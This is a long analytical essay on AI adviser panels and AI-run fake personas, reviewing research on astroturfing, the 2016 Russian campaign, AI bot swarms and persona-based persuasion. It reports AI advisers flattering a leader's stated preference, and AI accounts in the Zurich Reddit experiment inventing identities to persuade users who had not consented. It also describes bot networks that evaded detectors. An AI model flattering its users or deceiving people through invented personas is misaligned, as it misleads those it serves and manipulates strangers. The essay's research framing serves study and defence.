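The political scientist Alexander George proposed a more demanding arrangement in 1972, which he called multiple advocacy. A president should hear from advisers who really hold different positions and have comparable information, staff and influence. A neutral manager should make sure the weaker side gets a proper hearing, without promoting a policy of his own. Software makes some of this easy, since every AI adviser can have the same documents and as much time as it needs. But George wanted advisers from departments with their own experience and sources, while the minister's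 AI engineer and AI lawyer both work from the same file.

### Which remedies would help the minister

The simplest step is for the minister to hide his own preference, as Janis recommended for leaders of human groups. This is harder than it sounds, because a question like "Is there any real need to close the bridge?" reveals his preference, and an adviser that remembers last week's conversation may already know it. The minister could test for this influence by telling two of the advisers that he hopes to keep the bridge open and the other two that he hopes to close it. If each pair recommends what he said he wanted, the advisers were probably repeating his own opinion when they all agreed earlier.

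He should also have every adviser answer before seeing any other adviser's answer. This prevents the convergence that Bertalanič and Fortuna observed, and in their experiments agents working alone did no worse. Answering separately won't remove errors the advisers had from the start. Using different base models should reduce those errors, but the forecasting and law results suggest that many will remain. A human engineer who has inspected the bridge would probably add more than a fifth model would.

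Reporting dissent is useful if the report explains what the dissent implies. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 14 independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority has a 94 per cent chance of being right before the vote and an 84.5 per cent chance after an eight-to-six vote. A minister who saw only that the panel had split might ignore the panel altogether, as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants seem to have done with three-to-two votes. An objection from an adviser told to object is no better as evidence than agreement from one told to agree. The arguments might still be worth reading, but an adviser who always objects would soon be discounted, as Moyers was.

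Honesty requires telling the minister that all four advisers share a model, but this may not be enough, since Yousif's participants mostly failed to discount a shared source. A better display might show one verdict with four sets of arguments beneath it, so that he has no matching recommendations to count. Nobody appears to have tested this on people making decisions.

None of these steps will expose a chief of staff who has written the conclusion into every prompt, even if the models come from rival companies. To catch this, someone outside his control has to read the prompts and rerun the question with different ones. Bai and colleagues recommend that researchers vary the chair's personality in this way, as they already vary the model.

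### Why a leader might rely on it anyway

The panel offers the minister very little community. It gives him no friends, no rituals, and no believer's life to imitate. He consults it for ten minutes and closes the window. He may accept its advice about the bridge and a hundred other matters without changing his basic commitments, so bad decisions are a greater danger than conversion.

He may return to it more because of the people around him. His officials depend on him for promotion, his colleagues may want his job, and anyone he confides in might talk to a newspaper. An AI adviser has no career to protect and is available at midnight, so it can easily seem more candid than they are. But the research on deference shows that a model can flatter someone even when it has nothing to gain.

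The panel could also weaken any candid advice he still gets. Each time he consults it instead of a difficult official, that official loses a chance to object and may eventually stop trying. He may also miss what the official learned by going to look at the bridge, because the panel has only the information that somebody put in the file.

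## What fake peers have been shown to do to opinion online

The minister at least knows he is consulting a panel, but most attempts to manufacture agreement target people who have asked for nothing and think they are hearing from strangers like themselves. This is called astroturfing, which means running a centrally organised campaign that is made to look like the spontaneous opinion of many ordinary people. The name comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because the campaign imitates a grassroots movement.

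EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, finds an early example of astroturfing in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*. Cassius wants Brutus to join the plot against Caesar, so he forges letters from members of the public urging him to act. Boman (2023) describes a real case from the early twentieth century, a movement that urged Americans to use paper cups instead of tin ones at the well bucket to limit the spread of disease. The company that sold the paper cups, later renamed the Dixie Cup Company, founded the movement and never disclosed this. The advice may have been sound, but astroturfing deceives people about who is speaking, whether or not the message is true.

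Online, an organiser needs only accounts to create fake peers. Kovic et al. (2018) describe digital astroturfing as users pretending to be regular citizens to skew a debate. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Astroturfing and Fake Authenticity*, prefer a continuum on which the public can be more or less authentic and the organisation more or less sincere. For example, the public is real when a church asks its members to praise a sermon under their own names, but not when the church invents those members, even if it sincerely believes in the sermon. Most of the evidence on the effects of such campaigns dates from before AI could run the accounts.

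Suppose the woman had watched one of the Tuesday group's recorded sermons before she joined, and found 200 admiring comments underneath, all written by the organiser. She might conclude that most viewers admire the preacher, which is a belief about other people's opinions. She might come to admire him herself, which is a change in her own opinion. Or she might sign up for the group, which is an action. Any of these can happen without the others. She could decide that the preacher is popular and think less of the public, or sign up out of curiosity without believing anything he preaches.

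### Two comments under a news story

Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, tested how astroturfing comments affect readers' opinions. They showed 2,353 people invented Facebook previews of news stories, attributed to a reliable outlet. The stories were about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, Russian interference in the 2016 American election, and the use of toxic gas in Syria. Each preview carried two comments, apparently from ordinary users, doubting that Russia or its Syrian ally was responsible. The comments changed readers' opinions and made readers less certain of them.

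Some participants had received one of three warnings beforehand, according to EU vs Disinfo. The first said only that someone would try to challenge their views. The second also refuted some misleading arguments, though not those in the comments, and the third refuted the arguments that the comments went on to make. Only the third gave any protection, which had disappeared two weeks later. EU vs Disinfo concludes that "online astroturfing works", but acknowledges that this was an experiment and not real life. It is not a disinterested source, since its own material helped the researchers write the comments.

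A companion study by Zerback and Töpfl, *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, examined what readers thought the public believed. A few astroturfing comments shifted these impressions in the intended direction. Again, only the exact refutation helped, and only for a short time.

There are two ways to explain these results together. The comments may have made people think that many others doubted Russia's guilt, which led them to doubt it too. This would be social proof. But the comments also contained arguments, so a reader might have been persuaded by one and then assumed that other sensible people agreed with her. The warnings give some support to this second explanation. A general warning of manipulation should have made readers wary of the commenters, yet it did little, while refuting the argument worked for a time.

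*Science by social media* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2019) came closer to separating a message from its apparent support. The study varied blog posts about climate change independently of the readers' comments beneath them, so a post accepting the scientific consensus could appear above comments rejecting it. It reports that perceived social consensus linked what people had read to their own attitudes, as social proof predicts. However, researchers can randomly assign comments but not the impressions readers form from them, so the evidence for the last link, from impression to attitude, is correlational. People whose attitudes had already changed might have reported a different consensus for that reason.

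An earlier climate experiment, published in 2011, used whole websites instead of comments. People who visited the sites of astroturf organisations became less certain about the causes of global warming, and about the human role in it, than people who visited the sites of grassroots organisations. The grassroots groups supported environmental causes, so the two kinds of site differed in their message as well as their honesty. The experiment therefore shows that astroturf sites can sow doubt, but not that the false appearance of popular support caused it.

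People became less certain in both this experiment and the one on Russia. Doubt is probably easier to produce than belief, because a reader who meets an unexpected objection can suspend judgement without accepting anything new. Fake comments might help an organiser weaken the woman's attachment to her old church. Getting her to adopt another faith is a separate task, and neither experiment attempted anything like it.

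### False votes and visible popularity

Ratings carry no arguments, which makes them a cleaner test of peer influence. But a highly rated comment may be good, or it may have had a lucky start from a few early votes. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated the two explanations by casting early votes themselves. They ran the experiment for five months on a news site that MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* describes as similar to Reddit. They randomly gave some of 101,281 comments one false positive vote, gave others one false negative vote, and left the rest alone.

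A false positive vote made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25 per cent. The 32 per cent is a relative increase, so if five readers in a hundred would have voted for a comment anyway, between six and seven would do so after a false vote. The effect came partly from people changing how they voted and partly from more people voting. False negative votes had no such cumulative effect, because users corrected them with positive votes.

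Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, emphasises that seeing earlier ratings affects later ones, so the order of votes matters. An organiser would therefore gain most by posting fake ratings early, and would gain more from fake praise than from fake criticism. But the researchers counted clicks, which require no sacrifice, and a reader who adds a vote to a popular comment may agree with it more than she otherwise would or may simply have noticed it.

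Real popularity has a similar effect. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes an online market in which 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, all starting at zero. Every world had the same songs and the same kind of listener, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times.

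In all eight worlds, the hits were bigger and the failures worse than among people who chose alone. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were hits. Songs that people liked when choosing alone rarely did very badly, and songs they disliked rarely did very well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. When the researchers listed songs in order of downloads, instead of placing them randomly in a grid, the gap between hits and failures widened and success became harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence. Convenience may explain part of the change, since people often start at the top of a list.

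Their counts were true, but *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later market, with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the popularity ranking. Over time, the false popularity of most songs became real, as people downloaded what they believed others had downloaded. However, the very best songs eventually recovered, and participants downloaded less music overall, perhaps because the false ranking kept leading them to songs they didn't enjoy. Likewise, if an organiser's personas rave about a sermon that the woman finds dull, she may decide that the group has nothing for her.

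Markets may also recover through people who ignore the crowd. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this could happen. Many people pick the most popular option, but a substantial number choose what they think is best. Their choices give later arrivals a reason to do the same, and the better option gains support until it leads. This process needs a steady supply of real people who can see one another's choices. The Tuesday group has only one real person, and if she resists the others, the organiser can keep the next newcomer from hearing about it.

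### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

Field studies can show what happens when people meet fake peers among everything else they read. In the best-known campaign, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 presidential election. American government reports concluded that Russia wanted to help Donald Trump and to deepen political divisions.

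Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, used survey answers from 1,496 American Twitter users who had agreed to share their account names. They collected about 1.2 billion posts made by the accounts these users followed in the eight months before the election. Twitter had published the accounts it attributed to the Agency and to smaller Chinese, Iranian and Venezuelan campaigns, so the researchers could count the fake posts that had appeared in each user's feed.

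Sixty-three per cent of the respondents had at least one post from the Russian campaign in their feeds, which would amount to about 32 million American Twitter users. But most of the posts appeared in the feeds of a tiny minority. The table gives each group's share, with rough averages calculated from the totals that Eady and colleagues published.

| Respondents, by number of Russian posts in their feeds | Share of all Russian posts | Average per person over eight months |
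|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent (about 15 people) | 70% | about 32,000 |
| Next 9 per cent (about 135 people) | 28% | about 1,400 |
| Remaining 90 per cent (about 1,350 people) | 2% | about 10 |

Ninety percent of respondents had an average of about ten Russian posts in their feeds over eight months, and they may not have seen them all. Even in the final month, when the Agency was most active, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the group with the most Russian posts was already the most likely to support Trump.

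Most of the posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, and by election day retweets made up 75 to 80 per cent of exposure. A retweet from someone they had chosen to follow might have been more persuasive than a post from a stranger, but most users had no direct connection with the fake account that wrote the post.

Eady and colleagues then compared each respondent's answers in April with their answers just before the election. The questions covered general ideology and eight policies, such as building a wall on the Mexican border. People with more Russian posts in their feeds had not moved detectably towards Trump's positions. They did not see the two candidates as further apart, and the researchers found no sign that they had changed their vote.

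### What the null result can rule out

A study can fail to find an effect because there was none or because the study was too small to detect it. Eady and colleagues calculated how large an association their data could rule out. For 17 of 18 measures of policy and perceived polarisation, they could rule out anything above 0.2 standard deviations. Standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If it were 30 points on a 100-point scale, the limit would be six points. The actual estimates were much closer to zero.

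On voting, they estimated that the posts had lowered Trump's support by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 per cent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. They compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest win. Michigan was closer, at about 0.2 points, so the upper end of the interval is less reassuring than they suggest. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that these posts moved a large part of the electorate.

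It is much weaker evidence about rare but drastic changes. If the accounts had won over one respondent in 200, or about seven people, Trump's share would have risen by half a percentage point, which is well within the interval. Even the Unification Church kept only about 4% of its workshop volunteers, and a survey of 1,496 ordinary Twitter users could completely miss conversion at a lower rate.

The concentration of posts is a related problem. Eady and colleagues acknowledge that the heavily exposed respondents largely determine their estimates, and the top group contained about 15 people. Many of these were probably strong Republicans, and some may have started so close to Trump's positions that they had little room to move. The study therefore provides good evidence about light exposure but poor evidence about how thousands of posts would affect someone undecided.

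The posts were not assigned to users at random, so other differences between the users could also have hidden an effect or created one. The study covered only the text of posts on Twitter. The researchers also allow that the campaign may have worked indirectly, by persuading Americans that it had succeeded. Someone who wrongly believes that Russian accounts changed millions of votes may distrust the election result without ever having read a Russian post.

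An earlier study, published in 2020 by Christopher Bail and colleagues, examined the effect of interacting with the Agency's accounts, which is closer contact than having a post appear in one's feed. Among 1,239 American Twitter users, it found no evidence that these interactions substantially changed any of six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. But the data covered one month in late 2017, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the accounts.

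Neither study recorded whether users came to see a fake account as a friend, or whether one account kept up a conversation with the same person for weeks. Eady and colleagues also did not examine whether the posts changed what respondents thought most Americans believed, although Zerback and Töpfl had shifted such perceptions with a few comments. The Agency could have distorted many people's picture of public opinion without changing their own opinions.

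### Fake organisers and real rallies

The Agency sometimes got people to act. Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference, reported in 2019 that the Agency's employees had posed as American activists and organised dozens of rallies in the United States. Some apparently drew nobody, and others drew hundreds. In May 2016 one of its Facebook pages, Heart of Texas, called a protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Another page, United Muslims of America, called a rally in support of the centre at the same time and place, and people turned up on both sides of the street.

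Mueller also described how the Agency approached real people individually. It persuaded moderators of conservative social media groups to promote its material and recruited Americans for small political stunts, such as walking around New York in a Santa Claus costume and a Trump mask. A fake activist had given these people a job, as a congregation gives a newcomer a public task.

Most of the protesters presumably held the relevant views already. Someone who dislikes a mosque needs only a time and a place to protest against it, and the Agency supplied both. The rallies are therefore evidence that it mobilised people to act on their existing views, not that it converted them to new ones. Nobody appears to have followed up with the protesters to find out whether their views changed.

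The rallies did, however, bring strangers together, and any friendships formed at the one in Houston were real even though the organiser was invented. The organiser of a synthetic community could similarly use personas to start a group and then admit real newcomers, who would meet one another there. Part of the group's consensus and affection would then be real, and might survive the discovery that its first members were fake.

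### From opinion to conversion

The weak results from 2016 don't show that the Tuesday group would fail, because the contact is not comparable. A typical respondent in the Twitter study had a handful of Russian posts mixed in with thousands of others, while the woman spends every Tuesday evening with the same eight personas. Judging the group by that study would be like judging the Unification Church's workshops by how many people joined after walking past a member in the street.

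The experiments give the organiser only limited reason to expect that fake peers will change anyone's faith, since changing someone's impression of public opinion or prompting an extra download is far from converting them. Religious minorities have lived for centuries among neighbours who disagreed with them, and many have kept their faith while knowing what the majority believed. Their members do not seem to treat the number of believers around them as decisive evidence about God.

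Converts to small sects are even harder to explain with a theory based on perceived majorities. Miss Lee's recruits joined although they knew that almost nobody in America shared their belief.

The agreement that mattered to them was among people they cared about, while astroturfing usually produces agreement among strangers. There is a hint of this difference in the voting experiment, where the effect of earlier ratings depended partly on whether users were seeing the opinions of friends or enemies. Two hundred admiring strangers might persuade the woman to try the group for an evening, but whether she came back would depend more on whether she had begun to like anyone there.

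## What language models add to networks of fake peers

The fake accounts of 2016 could reach millions of people but were poorly suited to befriending them. According to *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), bots, or automated accounts, repeated themselves and were poor at conversation, while paid staff wrote more plausible messages but were slow and expensive. Staff also couldn't easily pass as many different ordinary people for long.

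Language models remove most of these limits. A persona can now have a biography, remember earlier conversations, express the same view in new words each time, and reply to what a person has just said. A lasting friendship needs all of this. If the woman in the Tuesday group mentions in March that her mother is going into hospital, a friend will ask in April how the operation went, and eight friends won't all ask in the same words. A patient human organiser could manage this with a notebook, but if each of eight characters sent the woman one message a day, and each message took eight minutes to write, the organiser would spend over an hour a day on a single possible convert.

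### The argument about swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that these abilities change what a propaganda campaign can do. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents have persistent identities and memories, and they coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform cues and people's responses. They need very little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

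The Tuesday group would have the first three properties and probably the fourth. It wouldn't need the fifth, since it meets in one place. It is in effect a small swarm aimed at one person, whereas Schroeder and colleagues are mainly worried about swarms that target the public.

Schroeder and colleagues expect a swarm of AI personas to work by posting the same view in many separate communities, written in each community's style, and adding likes. People who keep seeing the view conclude that most others hold it. Some then adopt it, because people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence, and real people begin repeating it alongside the fake ones. Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus. They also suggest that a swarm that stays in a community for a long time could gradually change the community's language, symbols and identity, which is closer to conversion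 than anything the campaigns of 2016 attempted.

This argument depends heavily on the claim about peers and evidence, which is less secure than the paper implies because the evidence for it from fake comments is mostly correlational. Schroeder and colleagues accept that the Russian campaign of 2016 had no detectable effect, but they use it to illustrate how costly and slow human-run campaigns are, limits that AI could overcome. AI could certainly have produced more posts, but that doesn't show that more posts would have persuaded anyone.

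The paper presents its harms as conditional on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. One of its authors, Kevin Leyton-Brown, regarded full-scale swarms as still theoretical, according to UBC News' *AI swarms could hijack democracy*. But three of his co-authors, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst, write in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that the danger "is not hypothetical" and point to networks that already exist. The two statements are compatible if those networks have some of the five properties but not all of them.

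Schroeder and colleagues also expect that people who learn how much online speech is artificial will trust strangers less and move into private groups. They think this could make conversation safer but expose people to fewer opposing views. A small scripture group that meets weekly and remembers everyone's name would seem like a safe place to talk, even if some of its members were AI personas, so public distrust of swarms might help its organiser.

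### Networks that investigators have found

In mid-2023, researchers found a network of more than a thousand Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams. They called it fox8, after a fake news site it advertised. One of the researchers explains in Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026) that careless programmers had failed to filter out ChatGPT's refusals, so some accounts posted that, as an AI language model, they could not comply with a request. Otherwise, the accounts held realistic conversations with one another and with people, which led Twitter's recommendation system to show their posts more widely. Neither the team's own bot detector nor software trained to recognise AI-generated text could distinguish the accounts from human users. The researchers plausibly suspect that many better-run networks escaped notice, but nobody can count them.

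In July 2024, the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted a Russia-linked network of 968 accounts on X (formerly Twitter). Marcus and colleagues describe it as an AI-enhanced bot farm whose accounts impersonated Americans.

Reports from AI companies in 2026 show organisers planning more durable characters. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of users, probably in China, who posed as American workers, students and mothers. One of their planning documents recommended trustworthy personas with everyday lives, who would post about lifestyle and current affairs and interact with one another to make their support look spontaneous. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

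Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform that ran about a thousand fake X accounts aimed mainly at Malaysian voters. Anthropic linked the platform to a company in Istanbul. The operators let each account behave like a real one for a while before using it in a campaign. Their dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one senior official, but the platform existed partly to manufacture views, and Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into real communities. In another case, someone created about 70 fake local news sites and more than 250 accounts to comment on their stories. Anthropic also disrupted an operation, aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK, that used a shared AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran.

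A fake institution can also lend credibility to fake peers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to promote the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts, and to reply to real users of the newsletter site Substack. Investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on the institute's website had been copied from elsewhere. The operation's social media posts typically had few views, though its channels on the messaging app Telegram generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

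Some newer networks need much less human work. According to The Indian Express' *Iran and China create first-of-their-kind autonomous AI influence campaigns*, US officials and security researchers said hundreds of AI agents had opened fake accounts and used them to post about politics with very little human involvement. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and attracted nearly 80,000 followers.

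An Israeli company, IntelEye, ran a similar network, which it called a safety experiment. The Israeli news site ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב* reports that the company bought about 10,000 accounts and let AI agents run about 1,000 of them. The agents tried to start conversations with people during arguments about Israel's election. Some accounts supported Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him, and the company said the model itself had chosen the topics and wording. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said its automatic systems had removed most of the accounts. The Saudi newspaper Okaz's *هل تحوّل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى سلاح في حرب النفوذ؟* reports that a founder of IntelEye admitted to only limited success in engaging users.

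These cases show that one organiser can run a thousand personas, and that some already do. They provide very little evidence about persuasion, because investigators counted accounts, views and followers, and a follower may be another fake account or someone who clicked once. AI companies see only the campaigns that use their own models and make mistakes. The newest networks use openly available models that run on the organiser's own computers, where no AI company can monitor or block them.

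### Whether better fakes persuade more people

The propaganda researcher Renée DiResta assessed the new campaigns in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, published on 5 October 2026. She accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards it as an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion.

A Russian campaign that switched to AI partway through allows a rough before-and-after comparison. According to PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, the campaign published far more articles on a wider range of topics after the switch, and readers found them as persuasive and credible as before. A campaign built on conversation might gain more from AI, because an article can't respond to a reader's objections.

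Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI personas in conversation on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, even slightly. From late 2024 to early 2025, the researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there without telling the forum's users.

The researchers randomly assigned each discussion to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies responded only to the post. For personalised replies, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. For the third kind, they trained a model on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would argue like the forum's successful members.

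Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reported that personalised replies earned deltas 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent and community-style replies 9 per cent. Ordinary users earned them about 3 per cent of the time, so the researchers claimed that AI was three to six times as persuasive.

The comparison with ordinary users probably overstates how persuasive the AI was. Many people on such a forum write a quick reply and leave, whereas the researchers' system worked on every comment. Posters had also invited disagreement, and a delta records only what someone was willing to say in public that day. The researchers didn't check whether the change lasted.

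The comparison between the three kinds of AI reply is more useful. Information about the poster made replies almost no more persuasive, and the replies meant to sound like the community did worst. This suggests that people were persuaded mainly by the arguments and little by the resemblance to a peer, although the model trained to sound like the community may simply have argued less well.

Some of the accounts also invented biographies. One claimed to be a rape survivor, one a trauma counsellor and one a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers didn't assign these identities at random, so their results can't show whether the stories helped.

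The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators revealed it in April 2025. The forum's users had not consented, and its rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. One prompt had told the model that users had given informed consent. The researchers replied that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, that they had checked each comment for harm, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such systems were. The moderators answered that people came to the forum to talk to other people, and that researchers could study AI persuasion without deceiving them. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university issued a formal warning, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish.

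The objections concern how the researchers obtained the results, and the results might still be right. But the researchers tested separate accounts that each made an argument to a stranger, not a community whose members vouched for one another, befriended a poster and invited him back the following week. The findings support the view that a single AI can be persuasive. They don't show how much seven more would add.

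### Choosing to hear from a bot again

Wanting to hear from a persona again is a small step towards a relationship with it. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that measured this with 1,265 people around the 2024 American election. Participants rated how much they believed a political statement, saw three other responses, and could then change their rating. All three responses came from people in the control group, but in the treatment group one came from a bot that gave accurate information in a style suited to the participant. Participants then saw six responses and chose three authors to follow. They did this three times with different statements.

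In the treatment group, 70.2 per cent of people followed the bot at least once. Someone who picks three of six authors at random will include the bot half the time. If they made a fresh random choice in each of three rounds, they would have an 87.5 per cent chance (1 − 0.5³) of following it at least once. If they chose at random in the first round and never changed, the chance would be 50 per cent. The observed figure lies between the two, so it can't show that people preferred the bot.

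Of those who followed the bot at all, 54.4 per cent did so in all three rounds. The two percentages imply that the average participant followed the bot in between 1.5 and 1.8 rounds, compared with 1.5 by chance. Participants therefore followed the bot about as often as a human stranger, or slightly more often. This would still matter to an organiser, because it happened even though participants knew a bot might be present and 51 per cent of the treatment group thought they had met one.

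The bot did change beliefs. Ratings on a five-point scale moved towards the truth by an average of 0.35 points in the treatment group and 0.10 in the control group. Participants who had met the bot also followed people with more accurate views, even when Proma and colleagues excluded the bot from the calculation. If a persona can influence which real people someone listens to, an organiser might use a few personas to steer a newcomer towards sincere believers. But this bot told the truth and could cite news articles in support. Each participant met only one bot, for three short rounds, and could not reply to it.

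### Campaigns on simulated people

Testing a swarm of AI personas on people without their knowledge would be unethical, so researchers have built simulated communities. In *IO Factory*, language models play ordinary users, called civilians, on an artificial social network. Other models play operators who run a campaign under the guidance of a hidden manager. Olejnik and colleagues ran each simulation with and without the campaign and compared how far the civilians' beliefs had moved, on a scale from 0 to 10.

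They ran 13 matched pairs of runs for each of two campaigns. Every run had 10,000 civilians, and the campaign runs also had 1,000 operators. The first campaign raised support for eating insects and trust in Russia by about 0.13 points each. The second lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. A further run with 100,000 civilians showed only that the software could handle that many.

All these movements were statistically reliable, but that means only that the simulator behaved consistently. Whenever a civilian encountered a relevant post, a model acting as judge rated it, and a fixed formula changed the civilian's belief:

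change = p × t × u × r × k × d × c

Here p is how persuasive the judge found the post, t is the civilian's trust in its source, u is a weight for that civilian, r reduces the effect of seeing the same post again, k is the rate at which that belief can change, d is the direction in which the post pushes, and c is the judge's confidence. The researchers set k in advance. If they had doubled it, each post would have moved civilians twice as far, so the size of the final effect depends partly on this assumption. Olejnik and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

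The formula also has no term for how many different people agree, so ten accounts that make the same point in different words count only as ten posts. The simulation can therefore show how far a coordinated campaign might reach, but it can't reveal social proof, or the reactance that might cancel it out, because the rule includes neither.

In other simulations, the models' own output determines when opinions change. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models and concluded that they do not change their answers as people do. The researchers gave each model the demographic details and personality scores of 341 real participants in an earlier experiment, then showed it what each participant had seen. The best model's first answers correlated only weakly, at 0.31, with those of the people it was imitating. The models also changed their answers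 more than people did. In 11 of the 12, the changes followed other people's answers more closely than the participants' changes had, and the difference was statistically reliable in eight. The models were fairly small and had little information about each person, so stronger models with fuller descriptions might do better.

Simulated groups show a similar tendency to agree. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected discussions among 2,832 Americans in 708 groups of four, along with the opinions members reported privately before and after. They then had language models play the same people. Models without special training converged in opinion much more strongly than the human groups did. Training on the human discussions reduced the difference but did not remove it.

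A simulation that relies on such models to imitate the public will probably exaggerate how easily a planted majority wins people over. *IO Factory* avoids some of this problem because a formula sets its civilians' beliefs, but models still write the civilians' posts. Simulations are more useful for studying the campaign itself than for estimating how many people would change their minds, which requires studying real people. Researchers can test whether a detector can identify accounts that coordinate without repeating one another's wording, or how a change to the feed affects the number of civilians who see those accounts' posts. They can also vary their assumptions about trust or repetition and see which conclusions still hold.

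The models' readiness to agree could also cause trouble inside the Tuesday group. If the organiser's personas resemble the models in these tests, they will settle their small quarrels too quickly to pass for a real congregation. When the woman says she doubts the doctrine, a persona that follows the opinions around it might also express doubt and unintentionally become her ally.

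## Whether AI personas can make a person feel they belong

In Lofland and Stark's sect, people grew attached to the members before they believed the doctrine. For the Tuesday group to work the same way, the woman has to feel that she belongs. The others must notice when she arrives, be pleased to see her, and accept her as one of them. She also has to do things with them, such as saying the closing prayer, and feel that somebody would be worse off if she stayed away.

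Researchers have often tested how people react when a machine is friendly to them or leaves them out. They have a little evidence about moving in time with virtual characters, and almost none about feeling needed by one. Most research on friendliness concerns a single companion, whereas a congregation offers membership of a group.

### A warm welcome

Software can quickly make a newcomer feel unwelcome. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, founded in Nigeria, has a chatbot called Apostle Stephen. Adam Fenton of Coventry University, writing with Chris Shannahan in Asia Times, describes asking it about the church's congregations in Coventry. It required his name, email address and phone number before it would answer. When he declined, it led him through a prayer for salvation and then asked for the same details again.

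Apostle Stephen behaved like a bad salesman, but people have liked much simpler programs. Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019), in *Mobile Health Interventions*, review several experiments from before language models were widely used. In one, a computer asked people intimate questions, such as what they felt most guilty about. When it revealed something about itself before asking, such as a tendency to crash at the worst moments, people told it more and liked it better.

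In another experiment, a computer praised people's suggestions during a guessing game. The researchers told some players that the praise was preprogrammed and unrelated to their suggestions. Those players still felt better, and rated the computer more highly, than players who received a neutral message. They responded just as positively as players who thought the praise was sincere. The woman may enjoy the personas' compliments even if she knows that an organiser wrote the instructions behind them.

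Grekin and colleagues warn that the effects in this research are small and that people respond more strongly to other people. They also describe a trial in which patients dependent on cocaine rated their bond with a computer therapy program above the middle of the scale, but below the bond patients reported with a human therapist.

Language models can do more than these programs. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that AI companions made people less lonely in the short term. In one experiment, a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people who chatted with a companion every day were less lonely after each session than before it, and on four of the seven days they were reliably less lonely than a control group. A further experiment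 suggested that feeling heard was the main reason, so an organiser's personas may make the woman less lonely by remembering details such as her mother's operation.

The week-long result probably overstates the companion's benefit somewhat. De Freitas and colleagues analysed only the participants who completed all seven days, which excluded anyone who found the companion tedious and gave up. They also measured loneliness immediately after a conversation, when the effect should be greatest.

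Longer trials are less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Overall, the chatbot made no reliable difference to people's social health or relationships. Users who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with family and friends. The researchers did not randomly assign the desire for connection, so this second finding is a correlation. Still, it suggests that people who want more social connection would be the most responsive to the Tuesday group.

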